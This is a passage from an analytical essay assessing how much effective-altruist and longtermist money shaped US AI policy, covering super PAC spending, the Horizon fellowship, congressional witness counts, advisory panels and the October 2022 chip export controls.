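The campaign for federal pandemic funding failed similarly in Congress. Guarding Against Pandemics, an advocacy group led by Bankman-Fried's brother Gabe, lobbied Congress to spend about $30 billion on preparing for future outbreaks. Conditions were favorable. Covid-19 had just killed hundreds of thousands of Americans, the White House had proposed $30 billion in March 2021, and the president's party controlled both chambers. The House passed a much smaller sum as part of a large spending bill, which died in the Senate. The Inflation Reduction Act, which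 replaced that bill in August 2022, did not include the pandemic funding. FTX collapsed that November, and the network lost its biggest political donor.

If Congress had approved the $30 billion, the White House's own proposal would have been the better explanation, though reporters could have convincingly linked the money to a billionaire through his brother's lobbyists.

By 2026 the AI industry was spending far more than Bankman-Fried had. Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict state regulation of AI, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, mainly from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Because the best-documented money on the safety side came from an AI company, the spending resembled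 a dispute within the industry more than one between the industry and philanthropists.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies, investors and executives had given over $180 million to super PACs and to groups that do not disclose their donors. That total includes money from Anthropic, so it combines spending by opposing sides. In April, Tech Oversight had already counted more than $190 million from technology companies in general. Meta also set aside $65 million for elections to state office, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Campaign Legal Center and Tech Oversight both want tighter limits on corporate power, so neither has an incentive to choose the lowest available figure.

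Campaign Legal Center published its count of donations on September 29, five weeks before the general election, too early to show what donors got in return. The group still argues that corporations "tend to get the policies they bought and paid for". That is a stronger claim than Baumgartner and colleagues' study of 98 issues supports, although that study examined lobbying rather than super PACs.

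Even a full list of winners would not show how much the money affected the results, because super PACs tend to back favorites and a high win rate may reflect good forecasting. A better test would compare the candidates' results with what polls and earlier results suggested before the advertisements began. Counting wins can also understate the money's influence. Tech Oversight quotes a report that describes the industry as ready to "discipline candidates who might restrain their power". A legislator might drop a bill after watching a colleague lose, or merely after hearing how much a super PAC has in the bank, and a count of races would not detect that effect on policy.

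### Why leaving out failures inflates influence

Most accounts of the network start with a policy the government adopted and then look for funded people connected to it. This overstates the network's influence because it leaves out the proposals that the same people pushed without success.

A hypothetical example shows how large the error can be. Suppose donors back 40 proposals and 10 become law, while comparable proposals without this backing become law 20 percent of the time. Eight of the 40 would have passed anyway, so the money added two. An investigator who studies only the ten laws will find a funded expert behind each and may credit the donors with all ten, five times the true number. If only five of the 40 had passed, the backing would not have helped at all, but an investigator who studied only those five could still credit the donors with all of them.

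We don't know how often similar proposals pass without this kind of help, and the rate is hard to estimate. Failed bills leave fewer documents, and journalists rarely write at length about memos that senators ignored. It is also unclear which proposals count as similar. For example, a licensing rule for AI developers has no obvious counterpart that lacked wealthy supporters. But a rough estimate is better than assuming that the rate is zero, as people do when they list only successes.

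Funders and their critics both tend to focus on policy successes and overlook failures, though for opposite reasons. A critic who wants to show that a network captured Washington will write about the chip controls and Biden's order, but treat as irrelevant Flynn's defeat, the lost pandemic money, and Blumenthal and Hawley's licensing scheme, which Congress has not enacted. A funder who wants more donors will also emphasize successes. When Coefficient Giving hired Watney, it praised his former think tank's "incredible track record of counterfactual policy impact", but it did not name any policy or explain what would have happened otherwise.

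Coefficient Giving was more restrained in a 2025 article appealing to other donors. The achievements it listed included tests of dangerous capabilities, data on AI progress, early policy research on securing AI hardware, and training courses, but no statutes or regulations. It also admitted that it had been slow to expand its technical grants. The article was meant to persuade rich people that their money would achieve something, so the omission of laws is mild evidence that Coefficient did not think it had a strong claim to any. The evidence is only mild because a funder already accused of running Washington had good reason not to boast about legislation.

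The giving could have been sensible even with a high failure rate. Berger told Smith that the early case for AI safety rested on "a low probability, but a really big outcome", and a donor who reasons that way expects most grants to fail. One success could justify a decade of grants. But the failure rate does affect how readily to credit the donors with any particular success. If the network had won nearly everything it asked for, a new law that matched its requests would be good reason to suspect influence, but its record in 2022 was far from that.

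## Counting people: fellows, witnesses and advisers

Critics of the longtermist network count people as well as dollars, because a grant affects a law only if somebody brings an idea to the officials who write it. They most often cite the fellows whom the Horizon Institute for Public Service places in Washington, along with witnesses at congressional hearings and members of official panels. Names and job titles are easy to check, but the totals depend heavily on which people the critics include.

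### How the Horizon fellowship works

Horizon's co-founder and director, Remco Zwetsloot, is a political scientist who helped launch CSET. While recruiting there in 2019, he met people who understood AI well but were risky to hire because they had never worked in policy, according to his account in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Open Philanthropy agreed to incubate a fellowship on a trial basis and paid almost $3 million for the first class, in 2022. Zwetsloot then set up Horizon as a separate nonprofit, which spent $2.66 million in its first independent year.

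Horizon has since found other donors, but its first funders kept giving. Good Ventures gave it $11.8 million in 2023, more than four times what it spent in that first year, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation, through which many rich technology donors give, has contributed millions more. When Politico asked Zwetsloot in 2023 how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy, he did not answer.

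Horizon chooses the fellows but does not assign them to offices. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reproduces the terms for the 2027 class. Applicants answer written questions, do interviews and take a short paid work test. Those who succeed train part-time for about three months, learning how the federal government works and how to write a memo. They then decide which offices, agencies or think tanks to approach, and Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews. The host must also agree to take them, and most fellows get several offers.

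Once a fellow starts, Horizon pays the salary and the host directs the work, so a congressional office gets a specialist at no cost to its budget. In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000. The 2027 class will earn $130,000, except for juniors, who will earn $78,000, and fellows in a new senior grade, who will earn at least $190,000.

The fellows do much the same work as other staff. In 2023 an Open Philanthropy web page said they would be involved in "drafting legislation" and teaching members about technology. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight thinks fellows should not do either on subjects where their funder has a policy interest. Zwetsloot replies that Horizon takes no policy positions and refuses money from anyone who wants the fellowship to produce a particular policy outcome.

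That rule stops donors from paying for a clause in a bill, but they can still influence which subjects Congress has the staff to work on. Horizon's donors fund specialists in AI and biotechnology, so an office that would rather have an expert on housing can't get one from Horizon. TechCongress, an older program that places technologists in Congress, treats this as a hazard. Its founder, Travis Moore, told Politico that it is "a red flag" when an applicant only wants to work on AI.

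Most fellows stay in policy. According to Binghamton University's notice, over 90 percent of alumni moved into full-time policy or government jobs. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation written for donors when Horizon had placed about 50 people, put the figure at 100 percent of those who had finished. Founders Pledge interviewed several fellows, and all felt that Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service. But people who got the fellowship are likely to think well of it, and Founders Pledge thought it was too early to judge the effect on careers. A better test would follow the applicants who narrowly missed a place. If most of them found policy jobs anyway, Horizon changed little except who paid its fellows for the first year or two.

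### Where the fellows went

The first two classes of the Horizon Institute for Public Service's fellowship had 15 and 20 fellows, according to *Want to work on US emerging tech policy?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. *Senior Program Associate*, a Horizon job notice, puts the total at more than 80 by early 2026, so the 2024 and 2025 classes together had about 45 or more. The same notice gives 35 for the 2026 class, the largest so far. *Program Director*, another Horizon job notice, puts the total at more than 100 at about the same time, but that figure may include people Horizon had chosen and not yet placed.

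In October 2023, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* named four senators who had a Horizon fellow: Democrats Martin Heinrich and Richard Blumenthal, and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. It also found current or former fellows at the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee, the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, RAND, and CSET.

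The offices' replies make that list less impressive. Young's spokesperson said his fellow worked on biosecurity and had "limited involvement in AI policymaking". The Commerce Committee's fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes chip factories and research, and the committee later hired that person full-time. Heinrich's office and the Science Committee said that senior staff supervised their fellows. Blumenthal's office would not say whether his fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI, was working on the senator's licensing plan, and Rounds's office did not reply. Offices have reason to play down a fellow's role to a reporter, but the answers from Young and the Commerce Committee are specific enough that a colleague could have contradicted them.

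The Washington Examiner later counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. This shows that the program isn't a Democratic one, but it isn't evidence of a Republican tilt, since 15 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about 61 percent of the time. The Examiner doesn't say whether it counted every congressional placement since 2022. If it did, fewer than a fifth of Horizon's fellows had gone to Congress, and most of the rest were in agencies and think tanks, where reporters have looked less closely.

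Think tanks that have hosted fellows include the conservative Heritage Foundation as well as Brookings and the Carnegie Endowment. Horizon also runs a training workshop with the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-center technology group. Harvard University's *AI Innovation Security Policy Workshop* (2026) says that many past participants went on to Horizon's fellowship or to the foundation's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship.

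Party balance answers only part of the criticism. Deborah Raji complained in 2023 that the network's members were "so homogenous in their ideology", meaning their fixation on future catastrophe, which Republicans and Democrats can share. A source close to Horizon told the Examiner that fellows vary on this too, and the Examiner reported that some fellows have published essays against the apocalyptic arguments and heavy regulation. Zwetsloot's examples of fellows' work include auditing AI tools for equity and helping to run the government's program of free Covid tests and masks. He chose those examples himself, six weeks after Politico's article.

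The newest program is easier to connect with the donors' priorities. In July 2026 Horizon advertised an AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which places experienced people in executive-branch offices to work on AI security. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) lists salaries from $170,000, and from $250,000 for those ready to take a senior role. In research on lobbying, allies in the middle and upper ranks of government mattered more than money, so a few senior fellows in the right departments could have more effect than dozens of junior ones.

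### The missing bill

No public record links a bill, or a clause of one, to a Horizon fellow. The closest case is the GAIN AI Act, which Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced in August 2025. It would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the most advanced chips. Senators added it to their version of the annual defense bill. Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow. The Washington Examiner asked his office whether the fellow had helped shape the legislation and got no answer.

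There is some circumstantial evidence that the fellow had influence. Many effective altruists favor tighter controls on chips, and while the fellow was there, Banks's office wrote letters about Nvidia's dealings with China. But it wrote them jointly with the office of Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and the Examiner mentions no Horizon fellow on her staff. Plenty of senators who worry about China also want tighter controls without a fellow's prompting. Crediting the fellow would require a draft or an email showing that the idea came from them.

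One of Horizon's own profiles describes a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee as "supporting export controls". Another fellow, at the Commerce Department bureau that administers those controls, studied whether the controls could reduce combined AI and biological risks. Both got offers to stay in government. The profiles show that fellows worked on a subject their funder cares about, which is what Stretton objects to, but they don't identify any outcome that changed as a result.

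A fellow's presence in an office that writes an AI bill is weak evidence of influence, because legislators who care about AI are the ones who want an AI fellow. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40 percent of the offices behind AI bills would have a Horizon fellow if fellows shaped bills, and 30 percent would if they did not. Finding a fellow in one of these offices would multiply the odds that fellows shape bills by only about 1.3, raising a reader's estimate from 50 percent to 57 percent.

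The lack of a documented case is also only weak evidence against influence. Congressional offices do not have to release their internal drafts, and staff rarely claim authorship of their employer's bills. A fellow's influence may also come mostly from explaining things or telling a senator that a lobbyist is wrong, which no text would record.

The shortage of other expertise makes such an effect plausible. Irwin (2026), in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*, found that as late as October 2026 no House member seemed to directly employ anyone who worked only on AI. In most offices, one aide covers AI along with several other subjects, and technical knowledge comes from committee staff. A fellow can have a lot of influence when nobody else in the office knows enough to dispute their advice. But legislators can work on AI bills without a dedicated staffer. Before he advertised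 the post, Moran, a Texas Republican, had already introduced a bill on reporting AI incidents and co-sponsored another on shutting down dangerous models.

### Other outside-funded staff

Horizon is a small part of a long-standing practice in which outside programs help Congress with technical questions. In 1995 Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on such questions, and outside programs have filled some of the gap since. Moore founded one of them, TechCongress, after working for a congressman on a cybersecurity bill that Moore did not fully understand. Nobody in the building could answer his questions, so he went to a big technology company, and having to do so made him "deeply uncomfortable".

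Companies also help pay for staff. Bordelon (2023), in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*, described six AI fellows whom the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) placed in the Senate that October. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising both Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI, proposed the fellowships to the head of AAAS in July and then wrote to friends, many of whom ran technology companies. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35 percent of the money. AAAS said that none of these companies could influence who became a fellow or where the fellow went, and Horizon says something similar about its own donors.

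| Program | Fellows | Main sources of money | Where they work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon, 2026 class | 35 | Open Philanthropy at first; now several donors | Congress, agencies, think tanks |
| TechCongress, 2026 class | 15 | Foundations, no companies (as of 2023) | Congress |
| AAAS AI fellows, 2023 | 6 | Five technology companies (35 percent), foundations, nonprofits, individuals | Senate |
| AAAS science fellows, 2023 | more than 270 | Mostly federal government, foundations and nonprofits | Congress, agencies |
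| Congressional Black Caucus Foundation, 2023 | 2 | Google and Facebook each sponsor one | House |

TechCongress's *Where They're Serving* gives the figure for its latest class and lists AI and export controls among the fellows' subjects. Counting only Horizon's fellows misses people doing the same job in neighboring offices, and sometimes in the same office.

Heinrich and Rounds each had a Horizon fellow and an AAAS fellow. Their offices evidently wanted more help than one program could supply, so Horizon probably added a person instead of filling a position that someone else would have taken. Horizon also gave $150,000 to help AAAS start its AI program, so a careless researcher could count the same six people twice, as industry staff and as longtermist staff.

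The White House had outside-funded staff before Horizon existed. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) summarizes Politico's reporting on Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Schmidt Futures indirectly paid Marc Aidinoff's salary while he worked at the Office of Science and Technology Policy, where he became chief of staff, and it had similar arrangements for other staff. The office's lawyers urged one employee to withdraw from a fellowship that Schmidt Futures funded. Brown computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian told Politico that Open Philanthropy was running "the same playbook".

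If he is right, longtermists are not the only ones who use this method, though it could still do harm. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation called the company-sponsored fellowships at the Black Caucus foundation almost certainly unethical, but he defended TechCongress and AAAS as a useful stopgap. Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, worries that fellows usually leave within a year or two and take their knowledge with them. Moore said that two-thirds of TechCongress's fellows wanted to stay in Congress and just under a third could. Horizon's 90 percent figure covers policy jobs anywhere, so it can't be compared with TechCongress's.

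### Eleven witnesses

Hearings leave a better public record than fellowships, and a quick count of witnesses seems to support the critics. *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, records a March 8 hearing with three witnesses, including RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) covers a House Science Committee hearing on June 22 with five, including Matheny again and CSET's director, Dewey Murdick. *Advanced Technology* (2023), from the Senate Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Spending Oversight, lists three for September 19, including Murdick and RAND's Jeff Alstott. People from RAND and CSET filled five of the eleven seats across the three hearings, or 45 percent.

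But all three hearings are in the sample because somebody from RAND or CSET spoke at them, so the share was bound to be high. One Senate committee held two of the three, and the September hearing was about threats to national security, on which RAND has advised the government since the 1940s. Repeat appearances also raise the share. If each person is counted once, Matheny, Murdick and Alstott were three of nine people, or a third.

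But none of the nine witnesses at three other hearings that year came from RAND or CSET, and adding them lowers the share to five of 20. The Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Blumenthal and Josh Hawley led held all three. In May it heard Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. In July it heard Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and in September Brad Smith of Microsoft, William Dally of Nvidia and the law professor Woodrow Hartzog.

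| 2023 hearings | Witnesses | From RAND or CSET |
|---|---|---|
| Senate Homeland Security, March 8 | 3 | 1 |
| House Science, June 22 | 5 | 2 |
| Senate subcommittee on emerging threats, September 19 | 3 | 2 |
| Senate Judiciary subcommittee, three hearings | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 5 |

A quarter isn't the true share either, since choosing the Judiciary hearings was just as arbitrary. A sound count requires setting a rule in advance, such as including every hearing in that Congress with "artificial intelligence" in the title, and keeping to it whatever the result. Neither Politico's articles nor the Examiner's contain such a count. They name people, which shows that the network was present but not how large its share was.

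The nine closed AI Insight Forums that Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, held in the autumn of 2023 present the same problem, because each had a different theme. The first included the heads of the largest technology companies, union and civil-rights leaders, and Raji herself. The eighth was about "doomsday scenarios", and its guests included Bengio, Russell and the head of the institute that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, but also an investor from Andreessen Horowitz. Someone who sampled only the eighth would conclude that longtermists ran the forums, although the first looks more like a meeting of industry and its critics.

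Photographs from inside the September forum show at least two Horizon fellows, from the offices of Senators Rounds and Heinrich. Both senators helped Schumer organize the series, so their staff would have been in the room regardless of who paid them. The photographs therefore add nothing to what the list of placements already shows.

### Who counts as a voice of the movement

Even with a fixed list of hearings, the share depends on how the counter classifies each witness. For the 20 witnesses above, it varies widely with the rule used.

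| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Works for RAND or CSET, counting each person once | 3 of 18 (17 percent) |
| Works for RAND or CSET, counting each appearance | 5 of 20 (25 percent) |
| Own organization or research center has ever taken Open Philanthropy money | at least 8 of 20 (40 percent) |
| The same, plus Anthropic | at least 9 of 20 (45 percent) |

Counting every grantee adds Altman, because of the 2017 grant to OpenAI, and Bengio and Russell, because Open Philanthropy had supported their research centers. But both scientists were eminent long before that, and Altman was running a company with interests of its own. Money is a poor guide to opinion in other cases too. The investor Shahin Farshchi, who testified in June, is a partner at Lux Capital, which had led the latest funding round for Hugging Face, the company of another witness, Clement Delangue. By the strictest financial test,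 as many witnesses at that hearing had ties to Lux as to the longtermist donors, but no one has accused Lux of capturing the House Science Committee.

Coding the testimony instead of the funding seems fairer, but it requires more judgment. In June, Matheny asked for research on systems that would "persistently follow a set of values", for safety tests before companies release large models, and for reports on very large training runs. These are longtermist priorities, but he defended them as ways to build consumer trust and keep the American industry ahead. He also asked for more money for the government's standards agency, which many companies wanted. One coder might classify the testimony as being about catastrophic risk, and another might classify it as being about competitiveness. A serious study would have at least two people code each statement separately and would publish how often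 they disagreed.

It is harder to tell whether an invitation causes influence or results from it. The March hearing shows how a committee chooses witnesses. Gary Peters, the Democratic chairman, said his staff had begun the process a month earlier and that staff of both parties interviewed every witness. The Republicans missed the deadline for naming theirs. At 8 p.m. on the Friday before the hearing, Ron Johnson proposed the psychologist Jordan Peterson, who would testify by video. Peters insisted that witnesses appear in person, and Johnson announced that Republicans would boycott the hearing. RAND supplied one of the three witnesses, and there would have been a fourth if the Republicans had found someone sooner.

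Chairs also choose topics before they choose witnesses. Peters opened that hearing with bias in criminal justice, college admissions and home loans, then turned to deepfakes, China and jobs. He did not mention extinction. Two of his three witnesses were Venkatasubramanian, one of the network's sharpest critics, and Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs a digital-rights group. RAND's presence evidently did not keep more immediate problems off the agenda. In June, Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, raised existential risk in one sentence of her opening statement, before any witness had spoken.

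Testimony can still change how strongly a legislator feels. After the September hearing, Mitt Romney said what he had heard from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". But Romney was the subcommittee's senior Republican, so he probably had a say in who testified. The word "underscored" also suggests he was already frightened. A better test of persuasion would compare what he said and sponsored before and after the hearing.

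RAND would very likely have received invitations without Open Philanthropy's funding, especially with a former White House technology official in charge, but CSET would probably not have existed. Murdick's two appearances are therefore better evidence of what the funding achieved than Matheny's two, although without Murdick the committees might have invited someone from another think tank who said similar things.

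### Seats on official panels

Advisory bodies have fixed memberships, so it is harder to pick a flattering sample. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018 to recommend policy, had 15 members. Schmidt chaired it, and Matheny, who was then the director of CSET, was a member. Winters notes that executives of Google, Oracle and Amazon also had seats while their companies competed for defense contracts. In 2021 the commission boasted that its work had "inspired hundreds of bills". That claim is at least as hard to verify as those of longtermist-funded groups, and it is larger than any they have made for themselves.

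In April 2022, Winters, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, criticized the commission for urging competition with China without offering specific protections against the harms of AI. ChatGPT had not yet been released, and Horizon's first fellows had not yet settled in. Raji and Venkatasubramanian later feared that longtermists would draw Congress's attention away from privacy and discrimination, but by Winters's account Washington was already neglecting both, for reasons that had more to do with industry and defense.

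The Department of Homeland Security's AI Safety and Security Board, which the Biden administration set up in April 2024, had 22 members. Thirteen were chief executives of companies such as Microsoft, Nvidia and Delta Air Lines, and several others led civil-rights or digital-rights groups. RAND and CSET had no seats. Two of the 22, Amodei and Altman, could be counted as part of the network, but only if AI companies are treated as longtermist organizations.

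The count is again low at the government's new AI Safety Institute. When the Commerce Department announced the institute's leadership that same month, one of the seven people it named was Paul Christiano, as head of AI safety. He is well known for his work on catastrophic risk and had founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had funded. His job was to design and run tests of frontier models for dangerous abilities. Such tests were central to the institute's work, so one seat in seven may understate his influence, although Elham Tabassi, the chief technology officer, also led key technical programs. But Christiano was among the most accomplished researchers in a very small field, and a government that wanted such tests might have hired him regardless of who had funded his work.

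## The US chip export controls of October 2022

The chip export controls are the strongest evidence that longtermist money changed American policy. Researchers at CSET proposed controls in 2020, took White House jobs in 2021 and worked on the rule that the government issued in 2022. Former officials, including a few who argued with the CSET group, have described in some detail what people did once they had access, which lists of fellows and witnesses don't show.

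### What the rule banned

On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring licenses, which it would normally refuse, for sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes layers of restrictions on the chips themselves, the software and machines used to design and make them, and the components China would need to build its own chipmaking machines. The chip restrictions combined a limit on processing power with a limit of 600 gigabytes per second on how fast a chip exchanges data with others. Both limits matter for AI because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results.

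The chip limits also applied to foreign companies. The bureau relied on the foreign direct product rule, which gives the United States authority over goods made abroad with American technology.

According to *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase*, a legal summary, the rule was an interim final rule, which let the Commerce Department skip much of the usual process, including public comment beforehand. Nvidia had learned only in August that it would need licenses for its two best chips, the A100 and H100. Without a comment period, there are no public drafts for researchers to compare, so the history of the rule depends mostly on what people remember.

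### From CSET to the White House

Two long accounts reconstruct the decision. WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future*, published in August 2025, draws on interviews with more than ten former officials and policy experts. The Wire China interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials. Some of the same people probably talked to both, so the agreement between the accounts is weaker confirmation than it looks.

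Both begin with papers that CSET researchers wrote before Biden's election. In February 2020 Tarun Chhabra co-wrote a report recommending that the United States and its allies coordinate their terms for selling leading-edge AI chips to China. That April, Saif Khan co-wrote a paper in favor of controls on chipmaking equipment, so that China would stay "reliant on democracies for state-of-the-art chips". In August Ben Buchanan identified computing power as a key input to AI and warned that the United States was running out of time to restrain China's access to it.

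By 2021 all three had joined the Biden administration, as had Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director. They worked in the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Chris McGuire, who had led research at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, helped them from the State Department.

The Wire China reports that Biden had approved the controls by early 2022. At a Christmas party in 2021, his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, was already asking why the United States shouldn't do to Russia what it was planning to do to China. Alan Estevez became the Commerce Department's top export control official in the spring of 2022. At a breakfast that is now the best-known part of the story, Chhabra and Matheny told him that they were planning something big and would need his help. They had already won the main argument by then, so they were briefing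 the man who would carry out the policy. Matheny left the White House that June, four months before the rule came out, and went on to run RAND.

Several former officials told WIRED that Chhabra's bureaucratic skill was central. A former Commerce official told The Wire China that the group "stretched the rubber band as far as it could go". This testimony is more credible than most praise of a colleague, because Commerce generally wanted a narrower rule and Estevez says he and Chhabra "argued all the time". The testimony also fits Baumgartner and colleagues' finding that allies inside government predict success better than money does.

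The rule matched the CSET papers well on equipment but went further on chips than they had recommended. Khan argued in 2020 that China should go on buying American chips, because a China that depended on them could not build its own supply. In 2021 some officials decided that dependence was no longer enough, since Chinese developers could still buy the best chips from Nvidia, and they set out to stop those sales as well. But the people who took the rule further included those who had written the papers, so judging their influence by how closely the rule matched the papers would understate it.

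### Jacobin's argument

Months before Politico wrote about Horizon, the socialist magazine Jacobin accused longtermists of driving the policy. Jacob Davis's 2023 article, *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China*, argued that public documents showed that longtermists had been "key players" in a decision that most commentators attributed to protectionism and hostility to China. A 2024 follow-up, *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China*, said that the controls gave every sign of having been "carefully directed" by CSET, and that CSET's alumni were ideally placed to dictate their contents.

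Much of this is right. Open Philanthropy supplied nearly all of CSET's early funding, and the researchers had written about export controls before working on them in White House posts. "Key players" is a fair description of Chhabra and his colleagues. It was also good investigative work, given that neither reconstruction had been published at the time.

"Dictate" is too strong, because the plan needed Sullivan's backing, the president's approval and the cooperation of the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments. In the ChinaTalk interview *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan called his position "always maximalist" and listed what he would have liked to do sooner. The 2022 rule did not use the foreign direct product rule to stop foreign companies from selling China chipmaking machines. It also left out the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need to receive data quickly. The administration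 added versions of both controls only in December 2024, a two-year delay that a group able to dictate the contents would have avoided.

The claim that CSET directed the policy as an institution is weaker still. In its review of 2022, CSET says it "actively contributed" to discussions of export controls that year. In May it proposed a new multilateral system of controls. In July it circulated a history of earlier satellite controls, which the United States had imposed alone and which had hurt American companies. Three months later the White House went ahead without Japan or the Netherlands, whose companies make some of the most important chipmaking machines. CSET alumni were pushing for this kind of unilateral policy even though CSET had just warned about it.

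Jacobin's claim about motive is the hardest to support. *Linkpost Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China*, a post that summarized the 2023 article for effective altruists, lists Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, among the longtermists whom Davis blamed. Some effective altruists objected that Schmidt had never argued for putting the long-term future first, and that he seemed to see AI much as an earlier generation saw the atomic bomb, as a dangerous technology that America should develop before its rivals. Others answered that he had warned of existential risk from AI. But people can worry about extinction without being longtermists, just as they can worry about a nuclear war that would kill their own children. Counting Schmidt as a longtermist would also make the congressional commission he chaired part of the longtermist network, which would remove one of the main alternative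 explanations for the controls.

Longtermism doesn't clearly recommend the controls either. According to the post, effective altruists want both to make AI safe and to avoid a war between great powers, and a policy that slows China's AI development but angers its government helps with the first goal and may harm the second. Someone who knew only that an official was a longtermist could not have predicted with much confidence whether the official would support the controls, while a China hawk's position would have been much easier to predict.

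By August 2026 Jacobin was blaming Silicon Valley instead. *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites’ Impunity* (2026) argues that the industry promotes the story of a race with China to protect itself from regulation. That may be true of the rhetoric, but it doesn't explain the 2022 controls well. Nvidia opposed them, and the three largest American makers of chip equipment hired a well-known lobbyist to limit the damage.

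### The personnel documents

In April 2026 the Washington Examiner published records, obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, of how Buchanan joined the White House. Matheny hired him from CSET under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to help shape AI policy. Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university every month.

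The documents confirm that CSET's founder brought a CSET colleague into government. They also weaken the suspicion that a donor was paying for a White House official, since taxpayers paid. Buchanan could still have had a reason to please the funders of his former center. He replied that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff", and that Trump had also used the same law to hire AI experts.

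The article's more serious suggestion concerns Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz was a major investor in the company's first funding round, worth $124 million, in early 2021, at about the time Matheny and Buchanan entered government. Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep chip controls. But Buchanan had published his argument about computing power in summer 2020, before Moskovitz invested. Chhabra now leads national security policy at Anthropic and Buchanan does some advising for it. Those ties are good reasons for caution about what they say today, but neither existed when they wrote their papers.

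Anthropic's founders did influence Buchanan, but through their research. He told ChinaTalk that the strongest technical signal was a 2020 paper on scaling laws by Dario Amodei and others who went on to start the company. The paper put in mathematical form the idea that models improve predictably as developers use more computing power. OpenAI's GPT-3 followed in May 2020 and seemed to confirm it. Anyone could have read the paper and tried the model, but in 2021 few people in government had drawn the same conclusion.

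### Who else wanted the controls

The first Trump administration had already done much of what the 2022 rule did, on a smaller scale. In 2019 it put Huawei, the Chinese telecom company, on the Entity List, which blocks a company from buying American technology without a license. This hurt Huawei less than officials expected, because suppliers argued that goods made outside the United States weren't American exports. So in 2020 the administration applied the foreign direct product rule to Huawei, which let officials stop factories in Taiwan from making Huawei's chips. The administration also added SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, to the Entity List and pressed the Dutch government to stop the equipment company ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China.

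None of this required a theory about AI. Kevin Wolf, an export control official under Obama, told WIRED that the action against Huawei covered items that "had nothing to do with any AI". Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) traces the change in attitude to Trump's 2017 security strategy, which treated China's economic rise as a military threat, and to a 2018 law that barred federal agencies from buying Huawei equipment. Longtermists had little to do with either the strategy or the law. McGuire told The Wire China that his side knew the chip supply chain had a chokepoint, and that Trump had shown the government had the tools to use it.

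The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence also recommended controls on chipmaking equipment, in a 750-page report in 2021. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the report shaped both the policy and the choice of people to carry it out. Gregory Allen of CSIS told The Wire China that CSET and the commission were the two most influential institutions outside government on the question. Matheny sat on the commission, so its recommendation is not fully independent evidence of convergence, but there is no sign that he persuaded the other 14 members to support it.

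The officials who worked on the rule had different reasons. Some told WIRED that they were explicitly thinking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses people in all intellectual fields. They feared that a country with a powerful AI could use it to build a better one and outpace its rivals. Others worried about narrower uses of AI, such as automated hacking or the design of biological weapons. Still others had concerns unrelated to AI, pointing to reports that a Chinese company had used American software to design chips for a supercomputer that then helped develop hypersonic missiles. The administration publicly justified the rule by citing China's military modernization and its use of surveillance against its own people. Estevez, who had spent more than three decades at the Pentagon, said that military planners would want a less advanced adversary whether or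 not AI was about to improve dramatically.

Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies". He said the administration had justified them by talking about nuclear weapons and code-breaking, and that all of this was true. He is right that the case for the controls doesn't depend on AGI, and many people who thought AGI was a fantasy supported them. But that doesn't rule out that he and his colleagues had AGI in mind in 2021, and he had reason to prefer the less controversial justification.

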